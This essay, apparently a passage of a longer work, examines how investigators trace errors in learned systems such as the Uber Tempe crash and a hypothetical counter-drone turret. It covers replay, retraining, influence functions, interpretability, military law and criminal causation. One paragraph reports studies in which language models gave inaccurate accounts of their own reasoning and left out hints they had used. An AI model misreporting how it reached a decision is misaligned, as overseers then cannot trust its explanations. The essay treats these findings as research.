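Any of these changes would probably have saved the woman's life, but the NTSB did not give them equal weight. It named the driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. As contributing factors, it listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of drivers and failure to guard against their growing complacency, all of which it attributed to an inadequate safety culture. Less than five months before the crash, according to Fortune (2019), Uber had cut the number of safety drivers in each car from two to one. The NTSB also listed the woman's decision to cross outside a crosswalk and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Because the NTSB investigates to prevent accidents and does not assign blame, its ranking does not measure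 each party's guilt.

The investigation examined the learned part of the software less closely. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* identifies the exact software version and explains the rules on tracking and braking, but it does not trace the changing labels to any training data. Uber fixed part of the problem without that explanation by changing the software to keep an object's earlier positions even when its label changes.

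Replay would work much the same way for the turret. Engineers who have the same frozen version and the raw sensor data can reproduce the shot. They can then add a friendly signal to the recording, or clean up the camera image, and see whether the turret still fires. If the sensors produce 50 megabytes a second, recording a ten-hour night takes 1.8 terabytes. Keeping only the two minutes before each shot takes 6 gigabytes per shot, but this smaller log would not help anyone investigate a hostile drone that the turret ignored.

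If the turret learns in use, the engineers must also save its weights as they were when it fired. A program with 100 million weights at two bytes each needs 200 megabytes per copy, which is practical to store, but the saving step is easy to forget.

### Comparing two versions

Uber compared software versions by replaying the crash on a later one. The company reported that the later version would have recognised the pedestrian correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact. Uber was assessing its own product, and the later version contained many changes, so the replay could not show which one mattered. Replay also becomes unreliable once the new version acts differently, because after the car brakes, its sensors would record a different scene from the one being replayed. Volvo's simulation avoided that problem but had to assume how the pedestrian would have walked.

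Suppose the base's developers replay 200 recorded scenes, none of which contains a hostile drone. The old version fires wrongly in 2 of them, and the new version fires wrongly in the same 2 and in 12 others. If the two versions were equally reliable and the scenes were independent, each of those 12 disagreements would be equally likely to favour either version, and the chance of all 12 favouring the old one would be 1 in 4,096. The new version is therefore almost certainly worse on scenes like these.

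This comparison takes little effort and shows the developers exactly which scenes to examine. But it doesn't reveal why the new version is worse, because they had simultaneously added a week of field recordings, adjusted the labels on some older ones, and started training from new random numbers.

### Retraining without the suspect week

The developers suspect the week of field data, so they train the program five more times without it, using different random numbers each time. The new programs fire wrongly in 3, 9, 4, 12 and 5 of the 200 scenes, an average of 6.6. The version in service makes 14 errors, so leaving out the week seems to remove 7.4 of the 12 extra errors.

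That figure is much less certain than it looks. The five runs used the same data and still ranged from 3 to 12 errors, which is another case of underspecification. By a standard calculation, a sixth run without the suspect week could plausibly give 0 to 18. The 14 also comes from a single run and may have been high by chance.

The old version's 2 errors may be misleadingly low. All five retrained programs made more errors than that. The changed labels could be responsible, or the developers may have picked the old version from several candidates because it happened to score well.

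A fairer test is to also train five programs with the suspect week included, each paired with one of the first five and started from the same random numbers. Suppose the results are as follows.

| Pair | Errors without the week | Errors with the week | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| 2 | 9 | 13 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 11 | 7 |
| 4 | 12 | 16 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 |

The week adds 5.2 errors on average. Because an unlucky start affects both programs in a pair, comparing the programs within each pair narrows the 95% range for that effect from about 0.4 to 10 down to 3.6 to 6.8. The data therefore explain a substantial part of the change, but less than the first comparison suggested.

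In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should ask how data change the whole range of possible outcomes. Some examples can change that range drastically without moving the average. At the base, a week of recordings could make some training runs much better and others much worse while the average stayed at 7 errors, so a developer who looked only at the average would think the recordings were harmless.

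The inquiry also has to decide whether to investigate if the data are dangerous in general or why this particular turret fired. The first question requires many fresh training runs. For the second, it would be better to resume the original training from a copy saved just before the suspect week, with everything else in the same order. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) also resumes from a saved state to check its estimates. It warns that the resulting scores describe only the run they come from, so a ranking of the most harmful data may not hold for another run.

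Removing examples one at a time takes far more computing than removing a week at once. *LoRIF* (2026) tested the removal of just 50 examples from a small language model's training set of only 1,024 short texts. To average out the randomness, it used 50 different starting points, each with one run on the full set and 50 runs that each left out one example, for a total of 2,550 runs. If one run for the turret takes six hours, testing each of 10,000 recordings once would take a single computer nearly seven years.

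### Estimating influence without retraining

Influence functions estimate the effect of removing an example without training the program again. The statistician Frank Hampel developed the idea in the 1970s, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted it to neural networks in 2017. Let $z$ be a training example, $z'$ the scene in which the turret fired, $L$ the program's error on a scene and $n$ the number of training examples. Removing $z$ changes the error on $z'$ by approximately

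$$\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla L(z')^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z).$$

The gradient $\nabla L(z)$ describes how the loss on example $z$ changes as the weights change. The matrix $H$ describes how sharply the loss over the whole training set rises as the weights move away from their trained values. The formula uses both to estimate how far the weights would move if $z$ were left out of training, and then how much that movement would affect the model's behavior on $z'$.

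The estimate can be accurate for one training example but far off for a large group. Suppose a program has a single weight, the typical speed of a hostile drone, and training sets it to the average of 100 recorded speeds. Half of them are 20 metres a second and half are 40, so the average is 30. The method predicts that removing one fast recording would lower the average by 0.1, and the true drop is 0.101. But the predictions for all 50 fast recordings add up to a drop of 5, while removing them all would lower the average by 10, to 20.

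This weakness matters at the base because a mistake there is likely to appear in many similar recordings. If forty clips of the same delivery drone all carry the wrong label, removing any one of them may change almost nothing. *Under the Influence* (2026) notes that leave-one-out tends to miss such group effects and is highly sensitive to randomness in retraining.

Recent studies differ more over when to trust influence functions than over the idea itself. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) presents them as a practical way to find mislabelled or unusual examples when retraining is impractical. *Integrated Influence* (2025) compares several methods on simple regression problems. Influence functions did about as well as the paper's proposed method when the training data had little noise, but fell further behind as the noise increased. Military recordings are likely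 to be noisy because of smoke, jamming and hurried labelling. *MathaMAGICal* finds that the validity of the estimates also depends on how developers train the network, so a method validated on one network may fail on another.

Researchers have started to use the technique on physical machines. *CUPID* (2025) uses it to connect a robot's performance to individual training examples, and *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) uses the same kind of estimate. Both also estimate the effect of adding a new example. At the base, it would make sense to use the technique to produce a short list of suspect recordings, which the developers could then remove as a group and test by retraining.

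### Looking inside the network

Engineers can also examine the numbers inside the network as it processes a scene. In a method called activation patching, they record those numbers for a hostile drone and for the friendly one. They then copy one group of numbers from the hostile drone's run into the friendly one's and see whether the turret's output changes. If copying that group alone changes the output from "friendly" to "hostile", they have found a part of the network that carries the decision. They may still need to search the training data to find out why training gave that part its role.

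The most detailed published work of this kind concerns language models. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced the internal steps behind some of one model's answers, and reported that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Anthropic said it took a few hours of human work to understand what the method revealed, even for prompts of only tens of words. A crew reviewing hundreds of shots could not spend that long on each, though an inquiry into one death could.

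The same work shows how a believable explanation can be wrong. The model added 36 and 59 by estimating the size of the answer along one path and working out the last digit along another. When asked how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school. In another Anthropic experiment that year, researchers slipped hints about the right answer into questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned this only about 25% of the time. These models are no longer current, but the experiments are good reason not to accept a machine's account of its own decision as evidence unless other tests support it.

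Image recognisers have a similar problem. Some tools highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered most to the network. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's trained weights with random numbers, and some of these tools still produced almost the same highlights. If such a tool outlined the drone's wings, an investigator might conclude that the turret had recognised the wing shape, when the tool had mainly traced the edges in the image.

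### What war removes

The Tempe investigators had an intact car, a cooperative manufacturer and a road they could visit, but investigators in a war may have none of these. A loitering munition that explodes on its target destroys its own memory, and jamming may have stopped it from transmitting any data beforehand. Bo cites a United Nations panel's allegation that Kargu-2 drones programmed to attack without a data link to an operator may have been used in Libya in 2020. Even if investigators had found the wreckage, there might have been no other record of the camera's images, because a drone that needs no link may not transmit them.

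Investigators may also be unable to reach the site. If the turret's shot lands across the front line, the enemy controls the wreckage and the witnesses, and may move either before anyone neutral arrives. The inquiry into a Patriot battery's downing of a British Tornado was easier in this respect, because the battery and the aircraft belonged to allies.

Better engineering does less to overcome secrecy. In *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024), published by the Lieber Institute, a centre for military law at West Point, Scott Sullivan gives three reasons why outsiders cannot understand an AI system: somebody may be hiding how it works, the outsiders may lack technical knowledge, or the system may work in a way that people cannot follow. He expects all three to apply to military systems and considers the last the most serious. Secrecy may matter more to a dead civilian's family, because an armed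 force that understands exactly what went wrong can still classify the answer.

Representatives of Uber and Volvo worked in the NTSB's technical group during the Tempe investigation. An outside military inquiry would probably have to rely on similar help from the supplier, which would have an interest in the result.

### What the Pentagon has to record

*Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), the Department of War (formerly Department of Defense) instruction that holds developers accountable for AI-generated code, may also make some of this tracing easier. The instruction, approved on 31 August, tells software teams to keep a record of the AI models, versions and "significant datasets used to generate or test software". The record joins a package of evidence about each program, much like the component lists that software suppliers already provide. One stated purpose is to make AI-driven components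 traceable.

Under the instruction, a team that uses an AI assistant to write code has clearly used a model "to generate software" and must record it. It is less clear whether the rule covers the radar tracks used to train the turret's recogniser, although the mention of AI-driven components suggests that it should. The instruction also does not define "significant", so the week of field data might look like a small routine addition until somebody traces five extra errors to it.

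To run a retraining test, the base's developers would need the data themselves, not just a list, along with the labels as they stood at the time, the random starting numbers and copies saved during training. The paragraph on records mentions none of these. The instruction also excludes research and prototype software until it moves into acquisition or use. By then, the team may have discarded the early training runs that shaped the recogniser's behaviour.

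Another paragraph requires teams to set performance benchmarks for each AI-enabled capability and monitor them continuously while it operates. A team that does this well at the base might notice errors rising from 2 to 14 before anyone is hurt. The international standard, the US-led political declaration on military AI of 2023, is looser. According to Sullivan, it asks for data sources, design procedures and documentation that are "transparent and auditable", but does not mention explainability.

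### Whether an attack needs an explanation

Some lawyers think that a commander should not use a weapon in an attack if nobody can explain its choices. The law of war requires a commander to judge honestly whether a person is a lawful target, weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage, and take feasible precautions. Sullivan doubts that a commander can do this properly without knowing which facts the machine relied on. His case is strongest for weighing harm against advantage, because the value of a target changes with the commander's plans and no test score can replace that judgement.

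Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, thinks that people expect too much of explanations. Many autonomous weapons use no AI. Their users need to know when the weapons work and when they don't, and training can teach this without turning soldiers into engineers. For systems that are opaque, Wood puts more weight on close teamwork between soldiers and machines, which he compares to the way soldiers work with animals. A handler can learn when to trust a dog without knowing what happens in its brain. Wood also worries that a system that explains itself will seem safer than it is, and the false explanations described above lend this worry some support.

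The comparison with a dog is less useful when conditions change. A handler has had years with one animal, but a software update can change how the turret behaves, so its crew may have learned how an earlier version behaved. Wood accepts that explanations help people design systems and troubleshoot unwanted behaviour. Tracing the friendly drone's destruction is troubleshooting, so his argument is no reason for the developers to do without explanation tools.

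In the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026), the weapons lawyer William Boothby asks whether good test results are legally enough if the system may be reaching right answers for wrong reasons, and he leaves the question open. This happened with the radar networks that identified vehicles partly by the ground around them. Boothby expects states to treat trustworthiness as a matter of degree and to set higher standards where mistakes would be worse. He also points out that when people make mistakes, others can usually find out what went wrong and learn from it, but with AI they may find out too late or never.

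A complete ban on unexplained systems would be hard to justify for a turret that fires only at small drones over empty desert, if its trials were thorough. The lack of an explanation is a much stronger objection to a system that recommends strikes on people in a town, because the commander has to make a judgement that nobody could make in advance during trials. In both cases, armed forces will probably repeat errors they can't trace.

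### Proving that a programmer caused it

Suppose a wrongful shot kills a civilian, and prosecutors suspect the programmers who added the week of field data. In a criminal trial, they would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the programmers' conduct caused the death. In the paired test, programs trained with that week's data averaged 11.8 errors, and those trained without it averaged 6.6. If the data never prevented an error, it accounts for 5.2 of the 11.8, or 44%. On that figure alone, a given wrongful shot would more likely than not have happened without the data.

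Replaying the fatal scene to all ten programs could produce much better evidence. Suppose all five programs trained with the week fire at the civilian and none of the other five does. If the week made no difference, the chance of this split would be only 1 in 252. Prosecutors could attempt this test only if someone had kept the recording and the training data.

Even a perfect trace would not settle causation in law. Bo explains that the but-for test works well for someone who points a loaded gun and pulls the trigger, but counts too many causes when many conditions were necessary. Legal systems therefore narrow the test, often by asking whether the accused could have foreseen the result, or whether it was the kind of harm that made the conduct risky. Another person's act, such as an enemy's false signal that nobody could have anticipated, may also break the causal link. Bo suggests holding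 programmers responsible only for risks that their own job required them to prevent, which would usually exclude a contractor's wrong labels.

This approach can help a prosecutor whose technical tracing has failed. If the programmers had learned from the trial report that the turret fires at people carrying long tools, and it then shot a farmer with a rake, the prosecutor might not need to identify which recordings caused the error. It could be enough to show that the programmers knew of the danger, had a duty to deal with it and released the program anyway. Without such a report, an untraceable error is likely to look unforeseeable too, which makes the responsibility gap that philosophers describe a practical problem of proof.

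Prosecutors also have to prove a guilty state of mind. Ordinary criminal law punishes negligent killing, which covers people who should have noticed a serious risk but did not. Bo argues that negligence is not enough for a war crime. For indiscriminate attacks, the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness, meaning that the accused knew of the risk and took it. Whether recklessness is enough at the International Criminal Court remains disputed. A programmer who carelessly failed to check the new recordings might therefore be guilty of a crime if the mistake caused a fatal road accident, but not if it caused deaths in war.

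The Tempe case suggests that prosecutors will find it easier to charge a system's user than its developer. They dropped the criminal investigation of Uber in March 2019 and charged the safety driver the following year. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' supervised probation. Bo regards the case as typical of a tendency to look for responsibility among users rather than developers. The evidence about the driver was also simpler, since a jury can understand a video of someone looking down. At the base, the log will record the commander's name, his choice of automatic fire and the time, while the programmers' part in the shot may be spread over thousands of recordings and several years of work.
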